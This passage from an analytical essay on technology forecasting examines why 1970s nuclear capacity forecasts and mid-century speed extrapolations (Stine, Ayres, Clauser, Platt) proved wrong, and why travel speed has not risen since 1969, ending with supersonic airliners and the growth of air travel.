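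In between, utilities rushed to order nuclear plants. In the first nine months of 1966, they announced more than 17 GW of new nuclear capacity, over three times as much as in all of 1965, according to Resources' *Nuclear Reactions*. Forecasters raised their figures so quickly that the top of one range tended to become the bottom of the next, as Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* describes. But the prices behind some of the early orders did not reflect what reactors cost to build. Gielecki and Hewlett report that Westinghouse and General Electric sold a number of plants at fixed prices and then had to absorb substantial unexpected costs.

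Gielecki and Hewlett report the AEC's 1972 forecast for 2000. Goodman and Krymm report the 1974 forecasts for 2000 by the AEC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. The table also includes a later forecast by Lane of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, from *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (1977). Lane's capacity figure is calculated from the output he forecast and his assumption that reactors would run at 69 per cent of their maximum. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 98 GW in the United States and 350 GW in the world. Each growth rate is measured from the capacity at about the time of the forecast.

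| Forecast | Capacity in 2000 (GW) | Growth assumed per year | Multiple of actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: AEC, 1972 | 825–1,500 | 15–18% | 8–15 |
| US: AEC, 1974 | 850–1,400 | 14–16% | 9–14 |
| US: Lane, written 1976 | about 690 | 12% | 7 |
| World: AEC, 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 14–16% | 7–11 |
| World: IAEA, 1974, most likely | 3,600 | 16% | 10 |
| World: IAEA, 1974, maximum | 5,300 | 18% | 15 |

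Even the lowest figure in every forecast range was at least seven times too high. The forecasts were also wrong about the direction of change by the end of the period. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites an official forecast of 1,200 GW for the United States, with almost 700 GW of the growth coming in the 1990s, when American capacity declined slightly.

The IAEA's forecasters expected the growth of nuclear capacity to slow, but much later and more gently than it did. World capacity had grown by about 29 per cent a year from 1965 to 1975, and another 25 years at that rate would have produced some 56,000 GW. In the IAEA's most likely case, growth slowed from 23 per cent a year in the late 1970s to 10 per cent in the 1990s. Growth from the same starting point to the capacity actually reached in 2000 averages 5.5 per cent a year.

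After oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, Goodman and Krymm estimated that nuclear fuel cost no more than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. A nuclear station would save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to recover its higher construction cost in three or four years. They listed financing, licensing and public acceptance as constraints, but still saw a good case for expecting nuclear stations to generate more than half of the world's electricity by 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about one-sixth.

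These forecasts fit the bare-rate mark poorly but fit the takeover and frozen-rivals marks well. In the covering letter to *Civilian Nuclear Power*, its 1962 report to President Kennedy, the Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that it had not tried to appraise how major research might affect the economics of other energy sources.

The IAEA overestimated both the world's total electric capacity in 2000 and the nuclear share of it. It expected 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity to be close to 40 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total was roughly 3,500 GW, and nuclear stations made up 10 per cent of it. The forecast was therefore about 2.6 times too high on total capacity and four times too high on the nuclear share. Together these errors made the nuclear forecast ten times too high, which slow growth in demand alone cannot account for.

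Lane predicted American output from each source, so nuclear power can be compared with its rivals. The outcomes below, in billions of kilowatt-hours, come from official American statistics.

| Source | Forecast for 2000 | Actual output in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 4,160 | 754 |
| Coal | 1,370 | 1,966 |
| Hydroelectric | 409 | 276 |
| Gas | 87 | 601 |
| Geothermal | 87 | 14 |
| Solar | 87 | less than 1 |
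| All sources | 6,200 | 3,802 |

He greatly overestimated nuclear power and underestimated coal and gas, as the supposed pattern would predict. But his solar and geothermal forecasts had even larger proportional errors, although neither was the leading technology of the time. He had given each a small round number. One forecast is also weak evidence, and other people in the 1970s disagreed with it. In Lane's survey, estimates of nuclear energy in 2000 range from 3 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) in a Ford Foundation conservation scenario to 94 from Westinghouse, which built reactors. The actual figure was about 8.

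### Why the orders stopped

American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973, according to Gielecki and Hewlett. They placed their last order of the century in 1978, and by 1994 nobody had completed a reactor ordered after 1973. Yet the number of reactors able to operate rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, because builders were still finishing earlier orders. Anyone who watched only capacity would have seen growth for more than a decade after the boom in orders ended. The IAEA lowered its world projections repeatedly between 1980 and 1987, as a chart in the IAEA Bulletin (1989) shows.

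Slower growth in electricity demand fits the timing well. Goodman and Krymm write that before 1973 forecasters firmly believed electricity use would keep growing by 7 or 8 per cent a year. At 7.5 per cent a year, use would grow sixfold in 25 years. American output only doubled between 1975 and 2000, so utilities needed fewer new stations of any kind than forecast. But they kept building coal and gas plants, so slower growth in demand cannot explain why they stopped choosing reactors.

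Cost can explain more of that. In 1979 dollars, forecasters in the mid-1960s expected a nuclear plant to cost about $290 per kilowatt, but plants due for completion in the mid-1980s cost more than $2,200. The extra construction cost outweighed the expected savings from cheap fuel. At 10 per cent interest, every extra $700 per kilowatt adds $70 a year, which cancels the whole saving that Goodman and Krymm expected. Reactors also ran less than planned. The IAEA's fuel estimates assumed 70 per cent of maximum output, but the American average exceeded 60 per cent in only two years between 1973 and 1987.

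Licensing is harder to assess, because stricter rules were one cause of the higher costs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC imposed new safety requirements and several plants had to shut down until they met them, but the last reactor order had come before the accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that the AEC had cleared its licensing backlog in 1974 and issued 13 operating licences in ten months. Meanwhile, utilities were running short of money and losing confidence in demand. This is good evidence that licensing did not trigger the fall in orders, but it does not rule out that licensing made later plants slower to build and more expensive.

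Public opposition closed or obstructed particular plants. Californians voted in 1989 to close Rancho Seco, partly because it ran so poorly. The owner of Diablo Canyon, also in California, first planned to start it up in 1973, and protesters were still campaigning against it in 1984. Gielecki and Hewlett note that polls sometimes showed support for nuclear power in general, although few people would accept a new plant near their homes. Opposition also raised costs, because a builder who has borrowed money pays interest for every year of delay.

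France shows that nuclear power could become a country's main source of electricity. Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* (1985) reports that reactors supplied about half of the electricity in France and Belgium by 1985. The French share was 78 per cent in 2002. France had few fossil fuels of its own and a single state-owned utility, which ordered reactors in large standard series. Goodman and Krymm had named France and Japan as countries likely to meet the conditions of their accelerated case. They were right about France, but far fewer countries met the conditions than their world total required.

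### Does the revival rescue the old forecasts?

Hunt (2026) reports in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* that world nuclear capacity was 377 GW at the end of 2025. Nuclear stations produced 8.4 per cent of the world's electricity that year. The IAEA has raised its projections six years running and now projects 641 to 1,045 GW in 2050 and 696 to 1,284 GW in 2060. In the high case, small modular reactors of up to 300 MW each would provide 28 per cent of the new capacity. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* reports that the International Energy Agency, a separate body, projected 728 to 784 GW for 2050 in its two main scenarios of 2025.

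Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, attributes the expected growth in nuclear power partly to electrification and data centres for artificial intelligence, according to KSL's *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. More than 60 reactors are under construction. But the high case in the 2025 edition of the IAEA's projections required an average of 26 GW of new capacity a year, compared with 5.9 GW a year over the previous five years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*.

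Earlier hopes of a nuclear revival are a reason for caution. Scoop's *UN Forecasts Growth In Nuclear Energy Industry* reported that the IAEA's most conservative estimate in 2005 was about 430 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide for 2020. Actual capacity reached about 393 GW. In 2008 the IAEA projected 473 to 748 GW for 2030. Reaching even the lower figure would now take about 19 GW of net growth a year.

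Forecasters have also underestimated nuclear power. In 2000, the International Energy Agency projected only 323 GW of nuclear capacity for 2020. According to Nuclear Engineering International, American official forecasts in the 1990s were also too low, even though the same forecasters generally overestimated oil, gas and renewables. By then nuclear power was no longer the exciting new technology, and forecasters may have given too much weight to its recent stagnation.

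The forecasts of the 1970s were too high, not just too early, even allowing for the revival of nuclear power. The IAEA's high case for 2060 is about a third of the capacity it once thought most likely for 2000. The World Nuclear Association calculates that capacity could reach 1,457 GW in 2050 if every country met its national targets. That is still well below the AEC's lowest world forecast for 2000.

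## The speed curves of 1953 to 1969

Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s also extrapolated the speed of travel, for which they had a much longer record than for nuclear power. The Wright brothers flew at about 30 mph in 1903, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth at about 17,500 mph in 1961. The American aerospace industry's committees expected the first human space flight to come only sixty years after their industry began, and in AIA's *Aerospace Forecast of Technical Requirements* (1960) they took this as a sign of how fast technology was advancing.

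G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, went much further. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), he predicted that people would travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982. The piece is an excerpt from a longer article, titled "Science Fiction is Too Conservative" according to Sullivan's *PREDICTION* (1996).

### From walking to rockets

Stine plotted the top speed of each means of travel against the date. His plot began with walking at 4 mph and running at 10 mph in 30,000 BC. Horses reached about 30 mph around 2000 BC, and ships about 40 mph by 1800. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. Aeroplanes went from 30 mph in 1903 to 200 mph in the 1920s, 500 mph in the late 1930s, the speed of sound (Mach 1) in 1947 and twice that in 1952, and rockets followed.

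He noticed that each device improved quickly and then levelled off near its practical limit, and that each big jump came from a new kind of device. The combined curve therefore kept getting steeper, even though each device's own curve flattened.

Some of his figures are doubtful. No ship did 40 mph in 1800, and H. G. Wells still treated that speed as a novelty a century later. Railway historians generally doubt the 1905 train record, and nobody flew at Mach 2 until November 1953. These errors have little effect on the curve's overall shape, but they are large enough to make precise dates suspect.

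### The air force forecast of 1953

Stine wrote that members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the speed curve in 1953 to convince people that space flight was coming and that the air force should prepare for it. He said officers used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and, shortly afterwards, escape velocity, the roughly 25,000 mph needed to leave the earth for good. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and sent a probe past the moon in January 1959. If Stine's account is accurate, this was a very good forecast.

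But Stine appears to be the only source for the story, and he published it more than three years after Sputnik. He did have a good informant, since he worked closely with William O. Davis, a former head of the office. The office also took forecasting seriously later. One of its officers, Major Joseph Martino, co-edited *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, the proceedings of an October 1967 symposium. This makes the story a little more plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone made the prediction in 1953.

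A forecaster in 1953 probably could not have got that date from the speeds of piloted aircraft alone. Those speeds grew from 30 mph in 1903 to about 1,600 mph in December 1953, an average of 8.3 per cent a year, and at that rate they would not reach orbital speed until about 1983. Unmanned rockets make the forecast much easier. An American two-stage rocket reached about 5,150 mph in 1949, and steady growth from 1903 through that point reaches orbital speed in about 1960. A forecaster who allowed for some acceleration could easily have said 1957.

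"Late in 1957" is still more precise than the data allow, so its accuracy was probably partly luck. The date also depended on political decisions that nobody could have predicted from a chart of speeds. In 1955 the American and Soviet governments both announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

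### Near-infinite speed by 1982

On ordinary graph paper, Stine's curve is nearly flat for thousands of years and then shoots upwards. He replotted it on semi-logarithmic paper, where each equal step up the page multiplies the speed by the same amount. Exponential growth appears there as a straight line, but his curve still bent upwards, so the percentage growth rate must have been rising. He then tried a logarithmic scale for speed and a reversed logarithmic scale for time, which presumably counts down to a future date, and the curve still bent upwards. He concluded that it would become vertical by 1982, and worried that this date might be too cautious.

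Stine thought other people's forecasts were wrong because their curves were too flat. Laymen expected progress to level off at once, scientists extended it at a constant slope, and science fiction writers, including himself, had used an ordinary exponential. The writers had therefore expected space flight in about 1975 and a moon landing around the end of the century.

Like Henry Adams's line to infinity, Stine's curve depends on doubling times that keep shrinking. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot described world population in the same way in *Doomsday* (1960) and calculated that it would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Stine attached no such condition to his forecast. World population is now a little over eight billion.

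The choice of curve makes an enormous difference. Take two points, 30 mph in 1903 and 17,500 mph in 1961. The second speed is 583 times the first, so a steady exponential through both grows by about 12 per cent a year and doubles every 6.3 years. Stine published no formula, but a simple curve through the same points that becomes vertical in 1982 is

speed = 30 × (79 ÷ years left until 1982)^4.8

On this second curve, speed rises about 28-fold each time the remaining years halve. The table shows the speeds from both curves alongside the highest speeds people had reached, all in miles per hour. The 1938 figure is Stine's round number for the late 1930s.

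| Year | Highest speed reached | Steady exponential | Vertical in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 500 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 1947 | 700 | 3,800 | 1,500 |
| 1953 | 1,600 | 7,300 | 3,700 |
| 1961 | 17,500 | 17,500 | 17,500 |
| 1969 | 24,800 | 42,000 | 175,000 |
| 1982 | – | 176,000 | infinite |
| 2000 | – | 1.3 million | – |

Both curves pass through the same two points, but the exponential reaches the speed of light, about 671 million mph, in 2057. The other curve reaches it 78 years earlier, in 1979.

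Stine's kind of curve fits the years before 1961 better than the exponential does, but its forecast was much worse. By 1969, when the Apollo 10 astronauts set the record in the table on their way back from the moon, the exponential was 1.7 times too high and Stine's kind of curve was seven times too high.

Most of the upward bend comes from a single step, the jump to orbit. Piloted aircraft had gained about 8 per cent a year in speed up to 1953, and the jump raised the average to 35 per cent a year for the next eight years. But the earth's gravity fixed the size of that jump, because a spacecraft has to travel at about 17,500 mph to stay in a low orbit. The jump is therefore poor evidence about how large the next one would be.

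### Curves for energy, lifespan and computers

Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed. He inferred from the curve that there must be a major scientific breakthrough within twenty years. This is circular, because the curve would continue only if somebody made the breakthrough. He also believed that other quantities were rising in the same way:

- Energy: by 1981, one person would control as much energy as the sun generates.
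- Lifespan: anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.
- Computer circuits: by 1970, one large computer or several linked ones might have as many circuits as the human brain, which he put at four billion.

The energy forecast, if correct, would have supplied the power that the speed forecast required. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, calculates that pushing a 100-ton ship to 99.99 per cent of the speed of light would take the energy of more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is still millions of times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. One person with the sun's output could launch about 600 such ships every second. But the earth receives less than a billionth of that output, and using anything close to all of it here would destroy the planet.

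The computer forecast was far too early. In 1971 the first commercial microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, and chips with four billion came about forty years later. Still, Sullivan credits Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computer power. Of the three curves in the list, only computer power kept rising at anything like the pace Stine expected.

Broderick mainly criticizes the speed curve for joining the histories of four or five quite different things. He compares it with sports records, which athletes keep breaking without anyone expecting a runner to cover a mile in a tenth of a second. He also suspects that Stine was partly trying to provoke his fellow writers. In a 1986 sequel, Stine left out the most extreme curves and predicted only that people would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature a century later.

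Stine's forecast clearly shows the prominence and bare-rate marks. It does not show the frozen-rivals mark, because he complained that other writers let one thing advance while everything else stood still. The takeover mark is also an awkward fit, because Stine did not think that rockets, the leading technology of 1961, would do everything. He expected some unknown device to replace them, so he projected the rise in speed rather than the machine producing it.

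### Ayres and the envelope curve

Robert Ayres, an American physicist who turned to forecasting in the 1960s, defended a more orderly version of the same idea, the envelope curve over the S-curves of successive devices. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisers, Hetman explains that forecasters extend this curve past the newest device to allow for successors that are still emerging or unknown.

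The method assumes that technical development has a kind of inertia. Engineers and buyers turn to a new device when the old one's performance begins to level off, or even earlier, so performance of the same function keeps improving. In *Turning Point*, Ayres (2006) still considered inertia the strongest argument for expecting economic growth to continue, though he had come to doubt that it would.

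There is a good case for the envelope method. In the late 1930s, someone who studied only propeller-driven aircraft could have shown that they would not go much faster than 500 mph, and would have been about right. But as a forecast of how fast people would fly, that limit would have been badly wrong within ten years, because of jets and rockets. An envelope forecaster would have expected speeds to pass it without knowing about either technology.

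Takeovers are much harder to recognise at the time. By Stine's figures, the aeroplane of 1903 was less than a quarter as fast as the best train of 1905. Anyone comparing the two then would have needed a reason to think that aeroplanes could eventually go faster than trains. An envelope drawn later leaves out the slow machines that stayed slow, so successions look more regular than they were.

A succession of technologies does not have to continue. One chart Hetman prints runs from express trains through cars, aircraft, missiles and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft, on a time axis that ends in 2000. He notes that the envelope should flatten into an S-curve in the long run. Some forecasters thought the method might detect breakthroughs in advance, but Hetman was sceptical about its progress because the literature had been using the same examples for a decade.

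Another of Hetman's charts avoids infinite speed by giving American combat aircraft a ceiling of 17,400 mph, roughly the speed at which they would be in orbit. This limit is physically sound and gives the forecaster an argument for the curve, but it is too high to restrain the forecast for the first few decades. The chart's formula puts combat aircraft at about 4,600 mph in 1980 and 9,900 mph in 2000, several times faster than anything air forces had.

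Hetman also describes using one technology as an early indicator for another, as when airliners follow combat aircraft after a delay. He warns that the delay is hard to estimate. The second technology may also stop following the first. According to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, airliners cruised at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s, and most of the fleet still averaged only about 500 knots in 1998.

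### Clauser's complaint about timid engineers

In the 1960s many people thought that the usual mistake was to expect too little. Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, a passage from a National Academy of Sciences study group report, complained that engineers and scientists were always too conservative about things like the speed of aircraft, the power of engines and the range of radar. He thought their immediate problems looked so formidable that they imagined a natural barrier ahead, where progress would level off like a biological population in balance with its environment.

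Forecasts about space flight gave him some support. The editor's introduction to Stine's article collects several from the years around Sputnik. They include forecasts by I. M. Levitt, a planetarium director in Philadelphia, and by the magazine Look, which based its timetables on pooled expert opinion.

| Forecast | First person in space or orbit | Space station | First person on the moon |
|---|---|---|---|
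| Levitt, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| Look, early 1958 | 1970–1980 | – | 1990s |
| Stine, after Sputnik | 1967 | 1970 | – |
| Look, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–1969 |
| Outcome | 1961 | 1971 | 1969 |

The early forecasts gave dates that were much too late, even though the forecasters already knew about Sputnik. Two years later, Look's experts got all three dates right to within a year or so. They had probably learned a lot from watching what the two governments were building and paying for. Anyone who knew the budgets for space stations and moon landings had better information than the speed curve provided.

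Clauser's "invariably" was too strong. In 1967, the year he wrote, forecasts of American nuclear capacity for 1980 were almost three times the actual figure. George Wise also compared older American predictions and found that forecasts of no change were as accurate as forecasts of change. Clauser's examples came from aviation and electronics, where progress had been unusually fast for decades. Forecasters in such fields will tend to look timid while the fast progress lasts, and Clauser could not have known how long that would be.

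He also gave no method for telling an imaginary barrier from a real one, and a forecaster who dismisses every barrier will eventually miss a real one. It was reasonable to be suspicious of the next barrier announced, because the sound barrier had turned out to be an engineering problem.

### Platt's case that the rise was over

Two years before Clauser's complaint, the biophysicist John Platt used the same biological comparison to argue the opposite. In *The Step to Man*, an article in the journal Science, Platt (1965) pointed out that a bacterial colony keeps doubling until it begins to run out of food, then slows down. He thought many of the century's exponential trends were about to flatten in the same way, and that people were living through a single great transition, comparable to adolescence.

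He wrote that the acceleration of travel was "finished", because travellers leave the ground for the air at around 100 mph and leave the air for orbit at around 17,000 mph. Astronauts had already reached orbit. The speed record rose by another 40 per cent by 1969, but only because people were then going to the moon. His limit was a good one for journeys from one place on earth to another.

Platt also argued that further increases in speed would change people's lives less. A century earlier, going round the world took months at sea, but in 1965 a civilian could reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day. He doubted that cutting this to six hours with supersonic airliners, or to one hour by rocket, would ever matter as much. Doubling speed does save less time when the speed is already high. On a 3,000-mile journey, going from 60 to 120 mph saves 25 hours, but going from 600 to 1,200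 mph saves two and a half.

He applied the same reasoning to spacecraft. Rockets could already go fast enough to explore the solar system, and he did not expect nuclear or plasma engines to shorten the journeys much. He thought the access to the planets that people gained in the next ten or twenty years might be all they would have for centuries.

Money was the limit in another of his examples. Physicists had raised the energy of their particle accelerators about 100,000-fold in 35 years, from 500,000 electron volts in the late 1920s to a planned 50 billion. Platt doubted that they could repeat that gain by 2000, because even a machine of 1,000 billion electron volts might need international funding and ten years' work by thousands of people. He was right, as the most powerful accelerator in 2000 reached roughly 1,000 billion, about 20 times the planned 50 billion.

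His main mistake was about computers. He estimated that they had become about 100,000 times better in some twenty years. He reported that designers could see a further gain of 10 or 100 times, but did not seem to expect another 100,000 in the next twenty years. Signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light, and he thought this limit was "no longer very far off". He also found it hard to see how even much more powerful computers could change people's lives as much as the existing ones had.

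Read literally, the designers' view was not far wrong for the fastest machines up to 1985, but speeds did not level off. The leading supercomputer of 1964 performed about three million calculations a second, and its successor of 1985 performed about two billion, several hundred times as many. By the end of 1996 the fastest machine performed a trillion, more than 300,000 times as many as in 1964. Prices had also fallen so far that households owned computers. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, argues that falling costs helped to sustain such trends by making innovation cheaper and letting more people contribute.

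The speed of light was a real limit, as orbital speed was, but engineers could work around it. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and a signal crosses a circuit a tenth of the size in a tenth of the time. Designers kept making the parts smaller, and later divided the work among many processors running at once. They could not do the same for travel, because the distance between London and New York is fixed, as is the gravity that sets orbital speed.

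## Why travel speed stopped rising after 1969

Nobody has travelled faster than the crew of Apollo 10, who came back from the moon at about 24,800 mph on 26 May 1969. NASA's Artemis II mission flew four astronauts round the moon in April 2026. NASA put their top speed at 24,664 mph, 130 mph short of the record, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* (2026).

The pilot, Victor Glover, later gave a much higher figure of Mach 38.89, or 29,839 mph, from the capsule's screens. That speed, which would easily be a record, is probably a conversion error. Mach 38.89 comes to 29,839 mph at the speed of sound at room temperature. Sound travels more slowly in the very cold air 50 miles up, at about 630 mph, so Mach 38.89 there is about 24,500 mph, close to NASA's figure. The higher number is also unlikely because a capsule falling to Earth from the moon's distance arrives at roughly 24,600 mph,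 whatever rocket launched it.

### Five separate records

The answer to when speed stopped rising depends on the vehicle.

| Series | Highest speed (mph) | Vehicle and date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed vehicle | 24,800 | Apollo 10, 1969 | Record stands |
| Crewed jet aircraft | 2,193 | SR-71 spy plane, 1976 | Record stands |
| Airliner | about 1,340 | Concorde, in service 1976–2003 | No supersonic airliner in service |
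| Typical airliner cruise | about 560 | Boeing 747, 1970 | About the same |
| Uncrewed probe | about 430,000 | Parker Solar Probe, 2024 | Still rising |

The jet speed record set in 1976 was only 6 per cent higher than one that a related aircraft had set in 1965, so military jets had nearly stopped getting faster before Apollo 10 flew in 1969. Airlines flew much faster with Concorde but later went back to using only slower aircraft.

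Only space probes have kept getting faster. The record was about 157,000 mph in 1976, when the German-American probe Helios 2 passed close to the sun, and the Parker Solar Probe has since nearly tripled it. But Parker gets almost all its speed by falling towards the sun and loses it again on the way out, so nobody could use that speed to get anywhere else.

### Drag, heat and fuel

An aircraft disturbs the air, and the disturbance spreads ahead of it at the speed of sound. As the aircraft approaches that speed, the disturbance can't move ahead fast enough and piles up into shock waves, which are abrupt jumps in pressure. Creating them takes energy, which adds drag. The drag starts to rise below Mach 1 because air speeds up as it flows over the wings. Airliners therefore cruise at about Mach 0.85, just below the speed at which drag rises sharply.

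An aircraft flying faster than Mach 1 constantly produces shock waves, which add drag. A Boeing 747 at cruising speed has about 17 times as much lift as drag, whereas Concorde at Mach 2 had only about seven times as much. For the same weight, Concorde therefore needed more than twice the thrust. Its engines were very efficient at that speed, which partly made up for the extra drag, but the slender body that kept drag down had room for only about 100 passengers. Concorde burned roughly 80 tonnes of fuel on an Atlantic crossing, or 0.8 tonnes per seat, around four times as much per seat as a 747.

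Heat also limited speed. At Mach 2 the air warmed Concorde's nose to more than 100°C, about as much as its aluminium could withstand over thousands of flights. Going much faster would have required titanium or steel, which cost more and are harder to work.

Rockets avoid the drag by leaving the atmosphere, but they have to carry everything they burn, including the oxygen. A good chemical rocket expels its exhaust at about 10,000 mph, and each extra 10,000 mph of speed multiplies the launch weight by at least 2.7. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 mph would therefore require a rocket about 12 times as heavy for the same payload.

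### The sonic boom and the American ban

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, explains the sonic boom in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Shock waves from different parts of the aircraft merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a crack or a thunderclap. The boom continues for as long as the aircraft flies supersonically, so if a high-flying airliner crossed a continent at that speed, people would hear the boom along a strip about 50 miles wide.

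In 1964 the FAA tested how people would react to sonic booms by having military jets boom Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with it. After a public backlash against such tests, the agency banned civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States in 1973. This shut Concorde out of routes like New York to Los Angeles, and only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. But Pan Am and TWA had given up their options on Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect and before oil prices quadrupled, so the ban was not the only reason so few entered service.

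In July 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure that reaches the ground, compared with about 2 for Concorde's boom. An airline could meet it with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, they never reach the ground. Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, did this with a small test aircraft in February 2025.

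The technique only works at speeds just above Mach 1. In still air, the aircraft has to fly slower than the speed of sound near the ground, which is about 760 mph. Sound travels at about 660 mph at cruising height, so the limit there is about Mach 1.15. That is a third faster than an ordinary airliner and would cut a little over an hour from a flight from New York to Los Angeles.

NASA is trying a different approach with the X-59, a research aircraft whose long nose is meant to keep the shock waves from merging. It first flew faster than sound in June 2026 and has since reached Mach 1.53, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). NASA will next measure the noise, then fly the aircraft over selected towns and ask residents about it. The FAA's proposal would not help airliners designed this way if their softened boom exceeded the limit.

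The law is changing slowly. President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, but the agency published its proposal seven months later (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). It still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it expects no applications for approval of a new airliner until it does. Final standards are due by June 2027. A bill that would also allow boomless flights was awaiting Senate action in July 2026 (DLA Piper, *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight*, 2026).

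### Door to door across the Atlantic

Concorde flew from New York to London in just under three and a half hours, and the flight now takes about seven, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). But whatever the aircraft, passengers might also spend five hours on the ground: an hour travelling to the airport, two hours waiting there, an hour getting off the aircraft and through border control, and an hour reaching their destination.

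| Aircraft | Flight (hours) | Door to door (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airliner | 7 | 12 |
| Boom's planned Overture, Mach 1.7 | 4 | 9 |
| Concorde, Mach 2.02 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Imaginary airliner, Mach 4 | 2.2 | 7.2 |

The Overture and Mach 4 rows include nearly an hour for climbing, descending and flying slower near land, an allowance inferred from Concorde's flight time. Concorde halved the flight time but shortened the whole journey by only 29 per cent. Doubling the speed again would save another 1.3 hours, but the aircraft would run hotter, burn more fuel and cost more.

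In Concorde's last years, a transatlantic return ticket cost around $10,000, while economy passengers on other planes could make the same trip for about $500. Someone who switched from economy therefore paid about $1,350 for each hour saved. The extra cost was much smaller for people who would otherwise have flown first class, and they were Concorde's main market.

### Nowhere on earth to use more speed

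Even if faster travel cost nothing, people on earth would eventually have no use for more speed. A spacecraft in low orbit takes about 45 minutes to go halfway round the world, which is as far away as any destination can be. John Platt made much the same point in 1965. A vehicle going faster than orbital speed would have to keep pushing itself downwards to avoid flying off into space.

The acceleration that passengers can tolerate also limits travel speed. If a vehicle accelerates hard enough to press people into their seats with a force equal to their own weight, then brakes equally hard from halfway, it crosses from New York to London in about 25 minutes. Crossing speeds rose by 5.7 per cent a year in the age of the aeroplane. In Resilience's *Ruthless extrapolation* (2012), the physicist Tom Murphy calculates that if this trend had continued after Concorde, the crossing would have taken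 19 minutes by 2012 and two minutes by 2050, and its speed would have exceeded that of light by 2200. The two-minute crossing would press passengers into their seats with more than 150 times their own weight.

Murphy also shows that extending the earlier trend would have led forecasters to underestimate today's travel speeds. Ships had improved by 1.2 per cent a year for a few hundred years, and at that rate a crossing would take 37 hours today. No liner is that fast, but an aeroplane makes the crossing in seven hours.

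Space travellers could use more speed, but nobody has gone further than the moon and its surroundings, so the crewed speed record is still that of a return from the moon. A crew returning from Mars would probably break it, even without a better kind of engine.

### Concorde's successors

Concorde was retired for several reasons, not just the operating costs that Murphy says were unaffordable. British Airways made an operating profit on it for much of the 1980s and 1990s, although the British and French governments had already paid to develop it. A fatal crash near Paris in 2000 and the fall in air travel after September 2001 hurt the service badly, and the cost of maintaining an ageing design was hard to justify for so few aircraft. But the economics do explain why no airline ordered a replacement.

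Overture is now the most prominent attempt at a supersonic airliner. Boom plans for it to carry 60 to 80 passengers at fares comparable to today's business class, and New Atlas reports 130 orders and pre-orders. UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* reports that the airlines' agreements are conditional, so they are weak evidence of demand. Boeing also never finished any of its planned supersonic airliners, even though 26 airlines had reserved 122 of them before Congress stopped paying for the project in 1971.

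The engine has been a particular problem for Boom's airliner. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other big manufacturers were not interested, so Boom decided to build its own. It first ran a prototype core on 21 November 2026 and hopes to test a complete engine in mid-2027. The core will go first into gas turbines for AI data centres, which Boom hopes will help pay for the airliner, but the company lost a $1.25 billion turbine order in September.

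Boom officially plans to carry passengers on Overture, its supersonic airliner, in 2029. Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, a Boom customer, said in October 2026 that this was "not going to happen", as EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports. In March he had put Overture's chances of entering commercial service at 50-50. Boom's airliner factory in North Carolina has been mostly idle since it was finished in 2024.

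### Did flying matter less once it stopped getting faster?

There is a good argument that aviation only became important to most people after speeds levelled off. On this view, the Boeing 737 and 747, the founding of Airbus, and electronics that let aircraft land automatically in fog mattered more than Concorde. They made flying cheap and dependable enough for weekend trips on budget airlines, and for Kenyan farmers to send produce to Europe in freight planes that would otherwise have flown back empty.

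Passenger numbers mostly support this. The world's airlines carried about 31 million passengers in 1950, 310 million in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. That is about one passenger trip for every 12 people on earth in 1970, and more than one for every two in 2019. British Airways carried about 2.5 million people on Concorde in 27 years, about as many as the world's airlines carried every five hours, on average, in 2019.

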